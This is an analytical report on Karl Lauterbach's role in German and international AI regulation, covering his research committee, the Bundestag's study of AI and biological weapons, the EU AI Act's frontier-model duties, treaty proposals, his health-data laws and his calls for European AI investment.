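# Karl Lauterbach on AI regulation and international governance

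## Who is Karl Lauterbach, and what influence does he have over AI rules?

Karl Lauterbach is a German physician, health economist and politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD). He earned a doctorate at the Harvard School of Public Health and headed an institute for health economics and clinical epidemiology at the University of Cologne before entering the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, in 2005. He was federal health minister from December 2021 to May 2025. He now represents constituency 100 in North Rhine-Westphalia, according to the Bundestag's *Prof. Dr. Karl Lauterbach* (2025), and chairs the Committee on Research, Technology, Space and Technology Assessment (the research committee). In autumn 2026 he was among the German politicians calling for international regulation of AI.

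His party governs in coalition with the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), but Lauterbach holds no government office. He therefore lacks the power to bring about much of what he asks for.

### What a committee chair can do

Under the Bundestag's rules of procedure, a committee's chair convenes it, draws up its agenda and leads its meetings. Lauterbach signed the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 14. Sitzung* (2026), the agenda for a meeting on 28 January 2026 that included a public session with outside experts. Article 43 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, also entitles a committee to demand the presence of any member of the government. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2025) lists a conversation with Dorothee Bär, the minister for research, technology and space, as the first item of a closed meeting on 15 October 2025.

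As a committee chair, Lauterbach has little formal power. He has one vote, and the committee's majority can change the agenda. The parliamentary groups, not the chair, pick the witnesses for hearings. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2026) for a research hearing on 15 April shows that the CDU/CSU put forward the head of an automotive industry association, the Greens the president of the Helmholtz Association of research centres, and the Left a trade unionist. The committee only makes recommendations on bills and motions, and the full Bundestag decides. A chair cannot give a ministry orders or negotiate with another state. The position does give Lauterbach a say in which subjects get a public session, and the title makes journalists more likely to call him.

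### Two expert sessions on AI risk

On 8 July 2026 the research committee held a public session on whether AI could make biological weapons easier to build. The committee discussed a study by the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), a scientific advisory body that a research institute in Karlsruhe has run for the parliament since 1990. The defence committee, not Lauterbach, proposed the study, and the research committee's predecessor commissioned it during the previous parliament, according to the preface of the full report, the Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

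Lauterbach signed that preface with five rapporteurs. His documented role at the session itself was that of host. The programme, also titled *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), lists a five-minute welcome by him. Harald König, who led the project, then presented the results, and TAB's head, Armin Grunwald, moderated the discussion.

Five experts spoke, according to TAB's *Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence*. Roman Wölfel, head of the German armed forces' Institute of Microbiology, spoke about the gap between theory and practice in biological weapons. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, discussed how far AI models supply dangerous knowledge. Lukas Milles, who designs proteins at LMU Munich, explained what AI-based protein design can currently do and for whom. Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio in Washington discussed ways to reduce the risk, and Una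 Jakob of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt spoke about non-proliferation.

TAB's main finding, in the summary *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, was that the evidence is inconclusive on whether AI substantially lowers the barriers to biological weapons, and that this currently looks unlikely for people with little or no specialist knowledge. TAB's reasoning covers three technologies.

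Large language models come first because amateurs might use them to learn what only specialists used to know. Several models beat human experts on written tests, some by a wide margin. Studies comparing people who have a model with people who have only a search engine have had mixed results, and outsiders can hardly check them because the researchers often withhold the tasks and raw data for security reasons. High test scores also don't show that a model can help someone grow a virus. In a first large laboratory trial, students with little or no laboratory experience did no better on basic virus-production tasks with language models than with ordinary internet tools. But the models in that trial dated from mid-2025, so they were about a year old when the committee met. TAB also left open how much a trained person, such as a doctoral student in biology, might gain.

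Protein design models raise a different worry. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requested sequences for known dangers. Researchers have shown that an AI model can redesign a toxin so that its genetic sequence evades current screening while the protein presumably still works. But experiments with current open-source models suggest that many such redesigns, especially of larger proteins, lose their function. For whole pathogens, developers lack the large, high-quality datasets that a model for constructing a new virus would need.

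The last of the three is the automated laboratory, which a customer can operate over the internet. It already removes some manual work, though using it well still takes expertise. TAB says it could require less expertise in future, for example if AI helps program and analyse the experiments.

Lauterbach's public tone has been more urgent than TAB's. By mid-September, the headline of Jochen Gaugele's interview *Lauterbach* in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, a Cologne newspaper, reported his warning that AI can "very soon" develop substances usable for terrorism. TAB gave no such timetable and held that nobody can reliably assess how the risk will change. It concluded from that uncertainty that governments should take further precautions now, so it and Lauterbach differ more over the forecast than over whether to act.

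The precautions TAB listed also show how little of this a research committee can do by itself:

- Mandatory screening of DNA orders would come through the planned European Biotech Act, which is EU legislation.
- Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, is work for governments. TAB suggested structured self-reporting and peer-review visits, as a less intrusive and more achievable alternative to short-notice inspections.
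- Controlled access to powerful biological design models would put duties on their developers. TAB warned that this could also hamper medical research, and proposed an expert panel that would reassess the risk regularly and tighten or relax the measures accordingly.
- Public research funders could require grant holders to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. This one lies closest to the committee's own field.

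The committee's other session concerned AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Bundestag's *Fachgespräch* (2026), dated 9 October, lists the subject as the safety of AI in the age of AI agents. A *Fachgespräch*, or expert discussion, is held to inform the members, not to vote on a bill.

### Who makes AI rules for Germany

Most of the binding rules on AI come from the European Union. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, amend and adopt it. Federal ministries negotiate for Germany in the Council. Under Article 23 of the Basic Law, the government must first let the Bundestag state a position on EU legislation and must take that position into account, but the Bundestag has no veto.

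The main law is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, but each state must set penalties and name the authorities that will supervise it. Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. The Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* traces the delay to the early collapse of the previous coalition in late 2024. The digital ministry's draft law of September 2025 would make the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecommunications networks, the central authority.

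The digital committee, rather than Lauterbach's, held the public hearing on that bill on 23 March 2026. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) includes the heads of the Bundesnetzagentur and the federal cybersecurity office, and the data protection commissioner, among the experts heard. So even within the Bundestag, Lauterbach, as chair of the research committee, is not in charge of handling the AI Act.

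Lauterbach has even less influence over treaties, because the federal government negotiates them. Under Article 59 of the Basic Law, the legislature must approve a treaty that regulates Germany's political relations or touches on federal legislation, but it votes on a finished text. Members who want a treaty on AI can press for one in debates, motions and interviews. The Greens, for example, introduced a motion to limit the risks of powerful AI systems, and Hausding (2026), in *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, announced a thirty-minute debate on it for 13 November. The executive also has the practical capacity, and is expanding its ability to evaluate advanced models independently, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026).

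### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can serve many uses. The dates below come from the 2024 text.

| Category | Examples | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; untargeted scraping of facial images | Nobody may market or use them | 2 February 2025 |
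| High risk | Hiring, credit checks, policing | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 2 August 2026 for most uses |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific duties | None |
| General-purpose AI models | Large language models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
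| General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Frontier models | The duties above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |

For frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, the last row counts most. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. A common approximation puts training compute at

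6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where parameters are the adjustable values inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the line. With 70 billion parameters and the same data the figure is 6.3 × 10^24, and the presumption does not apply.

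The threshold is a proxy, since compute only indirectly measures what a model can do. The Act therefore lets a company argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks.

Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way for companies to show that they comply.

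The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, and the Bundesnetzagentur would not supervise OpenAI's or Anthropic's models themselves. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

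As of December 2026, the prohibitions are in effect, frontier labs must meet the systemic-risk duties for their new models, and the Commission can fine them for breaches. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The debate over loosening the Act has mostly been about the duties for high-risk AI systems, which the Commission proposed postponing in November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

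### The company leaders' calls of September 2026

The German debate that Lauterbach joined began in September 2026, when leading figures in AI companies called for stronger rules and slower development of the technology. In *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, the Weizenbaum-Institut, a German research institute for the digital society, asked its researcher Sebastian Koth, who studies how digital markets come about, why companies would ask for rules that could restrict them.

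Large AI companies may support regulation for commercial reasons. They can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and rules that resemble what the leaders already do would mainly burden their challengers. A company may also sincerely believe that development is moving too fast. It would lose customers and staff if it slowed down alone, so it has reason to want a rule that binds its rivals too. A company can have both motives, and legislators can't judge from either whether the rule would be a good one.

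The request also posed a practical problem for Germany. The EU AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market. It does not regulate the pace of development, and it barely applies to a model that an American or Chinese company trains and uses only at home. A general slowdown would need the agreement of the American and Chinese governments.

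## What has he asked for on international agreements and frontier labs, and how specific is it?

Lauterbach warns about terrorism and proposes a very general remedy, international regulation. It is unclear which rules he wants, whom they should bind, and whether he supports any of the existing proposals for a treaty, an international agency or a ban on superintelligence (AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks). He may have answered these questions in posts, speeches or talk shows.

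### The statements of September 2026

The headline of Gaugele's interview quotes the warning as "KI kann sehr bald terroristisch nutzbare Substanzen entwickeln" (AI can very soon develop substances usable for terrorism). Headlines often shorten quotes, and this one could mean either that AI might devise a new harmful substance or that it might help people make one that specialists already know how to make. Helping people make a known substance would take a much less capable model. "Substances" also suggests chemicals and toxins at least as much as viruses, so the warning may go beyond the biological weapons that the research committee discussed in July.

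On 16 September, Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Politiker fordern internationale Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) reported that calls for international regulation were growing in German politics too. The caption under its photograph of Lauterbach describes him as warning of "Risiken durch unkontrollierte KI" (risks from uncontrolled AI). The wording is the editors', and "uncontrolled" is ambiguous. It could mean AI that no public authority supervises, which would call for inspections of frontier labs, or AI that its own developers cannot reliably steer, in which case the remedy might be to stop building it.

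Such a call would naturally go to the federal government, which negotiates treaties. But Lauterbach's criticism of the government in November was about Germany's lag in AI, according to *Lauterbach wirft Regierung zu wenig Ehrgeiz bei KI-Förderung vor* (2026).

### Is the danger as close as he suggests?

The best evidence so far on novices is the laboratory trial that TAB cited, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to use the internet with or without language models. About 5 per cent of the group with language models completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

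However, the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a modest handicap, no effect and more than a doubling.

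Lauterbach was also warning about the near future, not the models of 2025, and the headline doesn't limit the danger to novices. TAB left open whether AI might help trained people, who already have the practical skills that the participants lacked.

Later assessments give more cause for concern. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published in September, treated that model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. So if Lauterbach meant help with known substances, a leading developer was already taking precautions against it, but if he meant that AI would invent new ones, that developer thought its model was not yet capable of this. These are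 a company's judgements of its own products, and they don't measure what an attacker could achieve in a laboratory. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

Two reports from the weeks before the interview help explain the alarm. Walsroder Zeitung's *Chatbots liefern Bauplan für biologische Waffen* reported that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and expert on biological threats, was so shocked by a chatbot's suggestions that he had to go out for fresh air. Relman can judge whether a suggestion is dangerous on paper, but his reaction doesn't show that a less skilled person could carry it out. On 11 September, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *KI-Firma* (2026) reported that an AI company had blocked activity linked to possible bioweapons research. That is a reason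 to want safeguards, but it doesn't show that the attempt would have worked.

"Very soon" is a defensible worry about skilled users and known substances, but it goes further than the evidence as a forecast about amateurs or about substances that AI invents.

### Why would this danger need international rules?

A real danger doesn't by itself show that only an international agreement can deal with it, and it is unclear how Lauterbach reaches that conclusion. The usual argument is that someone planning an attack in Germany can use a model from another country, and that an attack prepared abroad can reach Germany. Strict rules in one country therefore leave people there exposed to lax rules elsewhere. Competition between labs also gives each government a reason to wait for the others.

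This argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), no government can recall every copy, and users can remove many of the safeguards. Common rules would have to apply before publication, in every country where a developer could build such a model.

It is weaker for models that people use through a company's own servers. The company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, and the EU can already impose duties on companies that offer such models in Europe. An attacker could still use the service from outside the EU, but a company that builds safeguards for Europe may well apply them everywhere.

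Some useful measures don't depend on controlling AI. Screening DNA orders, which TAB recommended, works the same way whichever model a customer has used. International treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons. A new agreement could add duties for companies whose models might help someone make these weapons: testing for dangerous abilities, keeping safeguards in place, protecting the weights against theft and perhaps not publishing them.

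Those duties address the terrorism risk Lauterbach warns about better than a ban on superintelligence would. A model could help a terrorist long before it surpassed people at nearly everything, so a ban that started at superintelligence would come too late. The main case for the ban is that people might lose control of a superintelligent system.

### Who is bound, and who checks?

A specific proposal sets out who is bound, what they must do, who checks compliance and what follows a breach. The phrase "international regulation" leaves all of this open. It could mean a binding treaty with inspectors or a declaration that companies sign voluntarily, and it could cover every developer or only frontier labs. It is unclear whether Lauterbach has asked anything of OpenAI, Anthropic or any other specific lab.

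Existing rules and proposals show how much detail is possible. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a short public appeal, in October 2025. PauseAI Germany, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, set out its demands in the Bundestag's lobby register in January 2026, under the title *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme*.

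| Question | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | PauseAI Germany | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of systems above technical thresholds, with no figures given | Nobody named |
| What must they do? | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Get approval for training runs and pass independent safety checks before deployment; build no superintelligence | Build no superintelligence until two conditions hold |
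| Who checks? | The European Commission | A new international agency | Nobody named |
| What follows a breach? | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model | No penalty given | No penalty given |

A general call like Lauterbach's gives the government little to accept or refuse. A minister could sign a non-binding declaration and say that Germany had done what he wanted. Still, a general call can help put a subject on the agenda, and a politician doesn't need to set out treaty terms in an interview.

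### Has he backed an existing proposal?

It is unclear whether Lauterbach supports or rejects any of the main proposals. His call for international regulation is compatible with all of them, but also with opposing the stricter ones.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. PauseAI Germany asks for a ban under international law with nearly the same two conditions. Neither sets an end date, so a ban could last indefinitely if scientists or the public remained unconvinced. In September, the Green politician Konstantin von Notz demanded a moratorium on new AI applications, according to *Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen* (2026). That is a different measure, since it would affect products well below superintelligence.

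PauseAI Germany wants an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Digital minister Karsten Wildberger of the CDU also called for oversight on the nuclear model, as *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026) reported in early September. The comparison can mislead because the IAEA inspects nuclear sites and checks what states declare about their nuclear material, while national authorities license power stations. An agency that approved individual training runs, as PauseAI Germany proposes, would have more direct power over companies than the IAEA has over reactor operators.

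Inspectors could find and monitor the large data centre needed to train a frontier model. But the finished model is a set of files that a thief could copy, and those copies are much harder to account for than uranium. To address the terrorism danger, an agency would therefore have to check how labs store and release their models as well as how they train them.

**Mandatory testing before release** is the proposal closest to the danger Lauterbach named, because testers can check whether a model helps with weapons before the public gets access. PauseAI Germany wants independent checks, and in a speech at the United Nations foreign minister Johann Wadephul called for better testing before release, according to ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026). If the lab can release the model despite a bad result, the test only informs people about the risk. Letting an outside body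 block the release would require somebody to decide how much risk is too much.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Lauterbach made his statements in September, before this call, so they cannot be an endorsement of it. But he could cite the call and its one-year deadline in a concrete demand that the federal government state which duties for frontier labs Germany wants in the framework and who should enforce them.

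## Where does he stand on the EU AI Act and on state support for AI?

It is unclear whether Lauterbach wants to keep the EU AI Act as it is, tighten it for frontier labs or loosen it. He has said much more about using and funding AI. As health minister he opened up patient data for research, including research with AI, and in November 2026 he called for Germany and Europe to build ambitious models of their own.

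### His part in passing the Act

Lauterbach was in the cabinet when Germany approved the Act. The member states' representatives accepted the text on 2 February 2024 and the Council gave final approval on 21 May, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German network of AI experts. A week before the February vote, Germany's consent was still in doubt. The KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of German AI companies, was somewhat surprised by the debate. It disliked parts of the Act, especially the definition of AI, but asked whether its failure might do more damage, since the European elections and the wait for a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months.

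Lauterbach's time in cabinet is weak evidence of his own view of the Act. The economics and justice ministries led on it, and the government's rules of procedure forbid ministers to work against an agreed position. The same government had also tried to soften the part that now matters most for frontier labs. In November 2023 Germany proposed, in a joint paper with France and Italy, that developers of large general models should follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. The final Act contains binding duties instead, so his time in cabinet could be cited as support for either strict or lenient rules.

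The vote on the German implementing law doesn't show Lauterbach's position either. The Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June 2026, ten months after the EU's deadline. The official minutes, *Amtliches Protokoll 83. Sitzung des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026), list roll-call votes that day on student grants and two military missions, among other things, but none on the AI law. Without a roll call, the Bundestag doesn't record how each member voted. It is also unclear whether Lauterbach spoke in the debate.

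His party, the SPD, voted for the law in the digital committee along with the CDU/CSU, while the Greens and the far-right AfD voted against it and the Left abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). Five other committees gave opinions on the bill, but the research committee did not.

Even a recorded yes would reveal little about his views on frontier models. The law names the German supervisory authorities, divides the work between them and sets out how they impose fines. The coalition's amendments added:

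- a non-public register of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure, which the Bundesnetzagentur will keep
- a joint committee of federal and state authorities to coordinate supervision
- a first review of the supervisory structure within 18 months and a second within three years, which must also consider how much bureaucracy the law causes

An accompanying resolution asks the government to check regularly whether the Bundesnetzagentur's advice to companies is efficient and practical. None of this changes what OpenAI or Anthropic must do, because the European Commission supervises their models.

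### AI in medicine

Lauterbach's record is much clearer in his own field. As health minister, he said in a speech at the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) in Heidelberg that Germany could become a world centre for AI-based cancer research. JournalMed's *Deutschland kann mit KI bei Krebsforschung an Weltspitze* reports that he based this on the large and uniform body of data held by Germany's health insurers, which he said neither the United States nor other European countries have in this form. He saw great potential in combining this data with the electronic patient record.

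Billing data and patient records complement each other. Insurers know which diagnoses doctors billed for, which drugs patients collected and when they went to hospital. Statutory insurance covers almost nine in ten people in Germany, so researchers can follow tens of millions of patients over years. But billing data contain little about how far a tumour had spread or what a scan showed. Patient records can supply some of that if doctors enter it in a usable form. Researchers could train a model on both to look for patterns that predict which treatment works for which patient.

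His claim about other countries overstates Germany's position. Germany has the advantage of size, but Denmark and Finland linked their national health registers decades ago, long before Germany had a working patient record.

Two laws from his time as minister, both in force since March 2024, were meant to make this research possible. In the foreword to a federal health ministry brochure on AI research, he wrote that they had laid the foundations for the health system's "KI-Readiness" (readiness for AI). The Digital Act (*Digital-Gesetz*) requires statutory insurers to set up an electronic record for every insured person who doesn't object. Under the Health Data Use Act (*Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz*), data from these records go to a national research data centre, again unless the patient objects. The act expressly permits using the data to train and test AI systems for health care.

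The most contested choice in these laws is using people's data unless they object, rather than asking for their consent. This gives researchers a more complete and less skewed sample, because people who sign up tend to differ from those who don't. It also means that research includes the data of many people who have never thought about the question.

The main safeguards apply after the data leave the patient's record. The centre replaces names with pseudonyms. Researchers must apply for access and name a permitted purpose, and they normally work on the data inside a protected environment. The law forbids them from identifying patients, bars uses such as setting insurance terms, and makes serious misuse a crime.

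Even under a pseudonym, a patient can be identified from the combination of a rare disease, an age and a region. Separately, in December 2024, researchers at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, demonstrated ways to get into other people's electronic patient records. The weakness was in the record system that doctors use, not in the research centre, but the centre depends on patients trusting the record enough not to object.

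The Health Data Use Act is far more specific than Lauterbach's call for international AI regulation. It sets out who may use the data and for what purpose, who decides on access, and how misuse is punished. He had a department to draft such details when he was a minister, but has none as a committee chair. The Act's safeguards protect patients from the people who build AI, while his warnings about terrorism concern what someone might do with a finished model.

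The research data centre belongs to the drug regulator, the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM). As minister, Lauterbach recorded a video statement about the institute. According to BfArM's summary, he said its expertise in AI was becoming more important for monitoring drugs, assessing applications for approval and handling reports of side effects. He therefore supported AI in the regulator's own work as well as in research.

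A system developed solely for scientific research falls outside the AI Act, so a university could train a cancer model without meeting the Act's duties. If a company then sold the model to hospitals as a diagnostic device, it would often count as high-risk, because the Act puts many products that already need outside assessment under EU medical device law in that category. Lauterbach would have good reason to take a position on how strict those duties should be.

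### The criticism of November 2026

Early that month, Lauterbach told a conference of the business newspaper Handelsblatt in Berlin that Germany's basic research was among the best, but that the country was too slow to turn it into treatments. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Lauterbach: Potenziale für Forschung in Deutschland heben* (2026) reported on 9 November that he blamed a lack of venture capital for start-ups and considered sums on the American scale hardly possible in Germany. He also said that the European Medicines Agency was good but often much slower than its American counterpart, the FDA, and that the EU was less willing to accept innovative study designs. He added that his committee was working on comprehensive recommendations for bringing research into practice.

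These remarks were about medicine, but he soon made a similar complaint about AI to the magazine *Der Spiegel*. The news agency dts summarised his comments on 21 November in *Lauterbach wirft Regierung zu wenig Ehrgeiz bei KI-Förderung vor*. Lauterbach had visited AI companies and laboratories in the United States and China over the previous months. He said both countries regarded Germany as "Zaungast und Kunden" (an onlooker and a customer). He was dismayed that, for the first time, Germany was not doing much to shape a new technology.

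The "first time" is doubtful, since Germany had little part in shaping smartphones or social media either. German researchers have also contributed to AI. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed a type of neural network in Munich that companies later used widely for speech recognition and translation, and a Munich university group helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. American companies made most of the money from such work. This fits his complaint about medicine, where he also saw good research lead to too little.

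Lauterbach called for a European alternative, with Germany and Europe developing their own ambitious AI models. He thought this was still possible but would take far more investment than the government plans. He supported digital minister Wildberger's initiative for more data centres, but said it would at best make Germany a marginal player. Data centres alone would not end dependence on American developers, because a company can rent one in Germany to run an American model. Building a competitive model also takes researchers, training data and years of funding.

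The government has set itself a lower target. *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026) reported that in August it was aiming for third place in AI and had apparently given up on a real top position. In early November, Wildberger presented "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030", a set of goals, indicators and measures that the ministries had agreed on. *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), from the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, judged it more of a report than a strategy. The group also noted that the target date falls a year after the current parliamentary term ends, and asked whether the plan had left out social questions. Lauterbach objected to the plan's scale.

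He gave no figure and said only that "andere Summen" (different sums) were necessary. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested well over 300 billion dollars in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI, while the German federal budget for 2026 is about 520 billion euros. Germany can't match that investment with public money. A smaller programme might still produce a useful model, but Lauterbach would have to say how good the model should be, whether one company or a European consortium should build it, and where the money should come from. His own party, the SPD, would have a large say in the funding because the 2025 coalition agreement gave it the finance ministry.

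He also warned German companies against continuing to rely on the leading American providers. He argued that when German industry uses their models, it helps to train them, loses its know-how and becomes easier to blackmail. Whether using a model helps to train it depends on the contract. Large American providers have generally promised business customers not to train on their data by default, although a customer can't easily check this. The worry about blackmail holds even if they keep that promise, because a company that has built its operations around an American model is in trouble if the provider or the American government cuts off access.

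### Can he promote AI at home and restrict it internationally?

Germany could fund medical AI generously and still press for strict limits on frontier models, because a program that finds tumours on scans can't help anyone make a nerve agent. Funding AI for biology is harder to reconcile with such limits, because a model that designs proteins for new drugs might also redesign a toxin.

His November demand is harder to reconcile with his September warnings. A European model could free German industry from American providers only if it were nearly as good as theirs at programming, engineering and chemistry. It would then have many of the same dangerous abilities, and its training compute would almost certainly exceed the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Another well-funded competitor would also give the existing labs more reason to hurry.

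A state that has spent billions on a national lab will also be reluctant to accept rules that delay its product. The joint paper of November 2023, issued while Lauterbach was in cabinet, is a warning of this. In it, Germany and France asked for the lighter rules that Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, and Mistral in Paris had lobbied for.

Germany could build a frontier model and also support a treaty whose testing and security requirements apply to every developer, including a German one. A general slowdown would be much harder to reconcile with that ambition, because it would preserve the American and Chinese lead that Lauterbach wants to reduce.

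Another is that an onlooker has little influence over the rules. This is only partly true, since the AI Act lets the EU impose duties on American companies that want to sell in Europe, even though the EU has no leading model of its own. But Europe's position is weaker if its industry can't do without those companies. A usable European model, even a somewhat worse one, would make it easier to enforce the rules against them.

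Such a model might also add little danger because more capable ones already exist. That argument is much weaker if the developer publishes the weights, as Mistral has done with many of its models. Lauterbach's two demands would fit together best if he attached conditions to the money, such as independent testing before release and no publication of weights if a model fails the tests. The dts report mentions no such conditions, and it is unclear whether he has addressed the tension between the two demands.

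## How do his calls compare with the positions of the SPD and the federal government?

The CDU ministers in the federal government have asked for more specific controls on frontier models than Lauterbach has. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wants a global supervisory agency, and foreign minister Johann Wadephul wants better testing before release. It is unclear whether the SPD, their coalition partner, has its own position on frontier labs.

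### Does Lauterbach speak for the SPD?

Lauterbach most likely speaks for himself. The SPD's parliamentary group has its own spokesman on digital policy, Johannes Schätzl, and Lauterbach's role as a committee chair gives him no mandate to speak for the party. When the Bundestag first debated the German law implementing the AI Act, on 20 March 2026, the SPD's speaker was Carolin Wagner, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 66. Sitzung* (2026). In November Lauterbach criticised the federal government's AI plans although the SPD is part of that government, which an official spokesman would be less likely to do.

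The SPD's programmes offer little to compare with Lauterbach's calls. Its basic programme dates from 2007, long before frontier models existed, and the party plans to replace it. In their 2021 coalition agreement, the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP backed the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating, and wanted EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. That demand reflected concern about how the state might use AI against people, whereas Lauterbach warns about terrorists.

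The SPD's 2025 coalition agreement with the CDU/CSU puts more weight on growth. The parties promised to implement the AI Act with little bureaucracy and planned a programme for 100,000 AI chips. They also wrote that companies using AI must train their staff and handle workplace data fairly, a natural concern for the SPD, which is close to the trade unions.

A coalition agreement is a compromise, so it doesn't show what the SPD would do alone. The SPD's support for the implementing law in June is also weak evidence of the party's own position, because coalition partners in Germany normally commit to voting together.

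The SPD also doesn't run the ministries that could make policy on frontier labs. CDU and CSU politicians head the digital, foreign, research and economics ministries. The SPD holds the labour and justice ministries, which deal with matters such as AI in the workplace and liability. Its control of the finance ministry also gives it influence over spending. Lauterbach would have to win over his own party and then its coalition partners.

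### What have Merz and Wildberger said about the AI Act?

In his opening speech at the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, on 19 April 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz of the CDU said the government would push to free industrial AI from the "overly restrictive straitjacket of the EU's regulatory framework". The English wording comes from *Adoption without foundation* (2026) in Superintelligence, a newsletter on AI in Europe. Merz is often quoted as calling the AI Act a straitjacket, but his remark was about AI in industry, and the EU's framework includes other laws, such as the Data Act, which governs who may use the data that connected machines produce.

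Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, made a similar complaint at the fair. He said most of the company's one-billion-euro investment in industrial AI would go to the United States, and called it nonsense to treat machine data like personal data. Busch has an obvious interest in lighter rules. His complaint about data is also a weak argument against the AI Act, which sorts AI systems mainly by their use.

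Manufacturers do face overlapping laws, though. If AI performs a safety function in a machine, they must often comply with both machinery law and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Lauterbach could support Merz on industrial AI and still want strict rules for OpenAI or Anthropic. Looser rules for factory robots need not weaken the duties of frontier labs, because those duties fall on the company that develops a general-purpose model, whether its customers use the model in a factory or at home.

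Wildberger made a different distinction in May 2026, between developing AI and selling it. On the ntv programme *Blome & Pfeffer* he said that Germany and Europe needed more freedom to design technology, and that regulating development in a way that kept a product from ever being created was "impossible". But he also insisted on strict safety tests before any product reaches the market, according to osna.fm's *German Minister Calls for Tech Freedom, Warning Against Premature AI Regulation*. He wanted to keep the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two EU laws that mainly affect large American platforms.

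Most of the AI Act already matches Wildberger's position, because it regulates products that companies put on the market or into use. For the most capable models, however, developers may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and they must also consider risks that arise during development.

### How did the dispute over the digital omnibus end?

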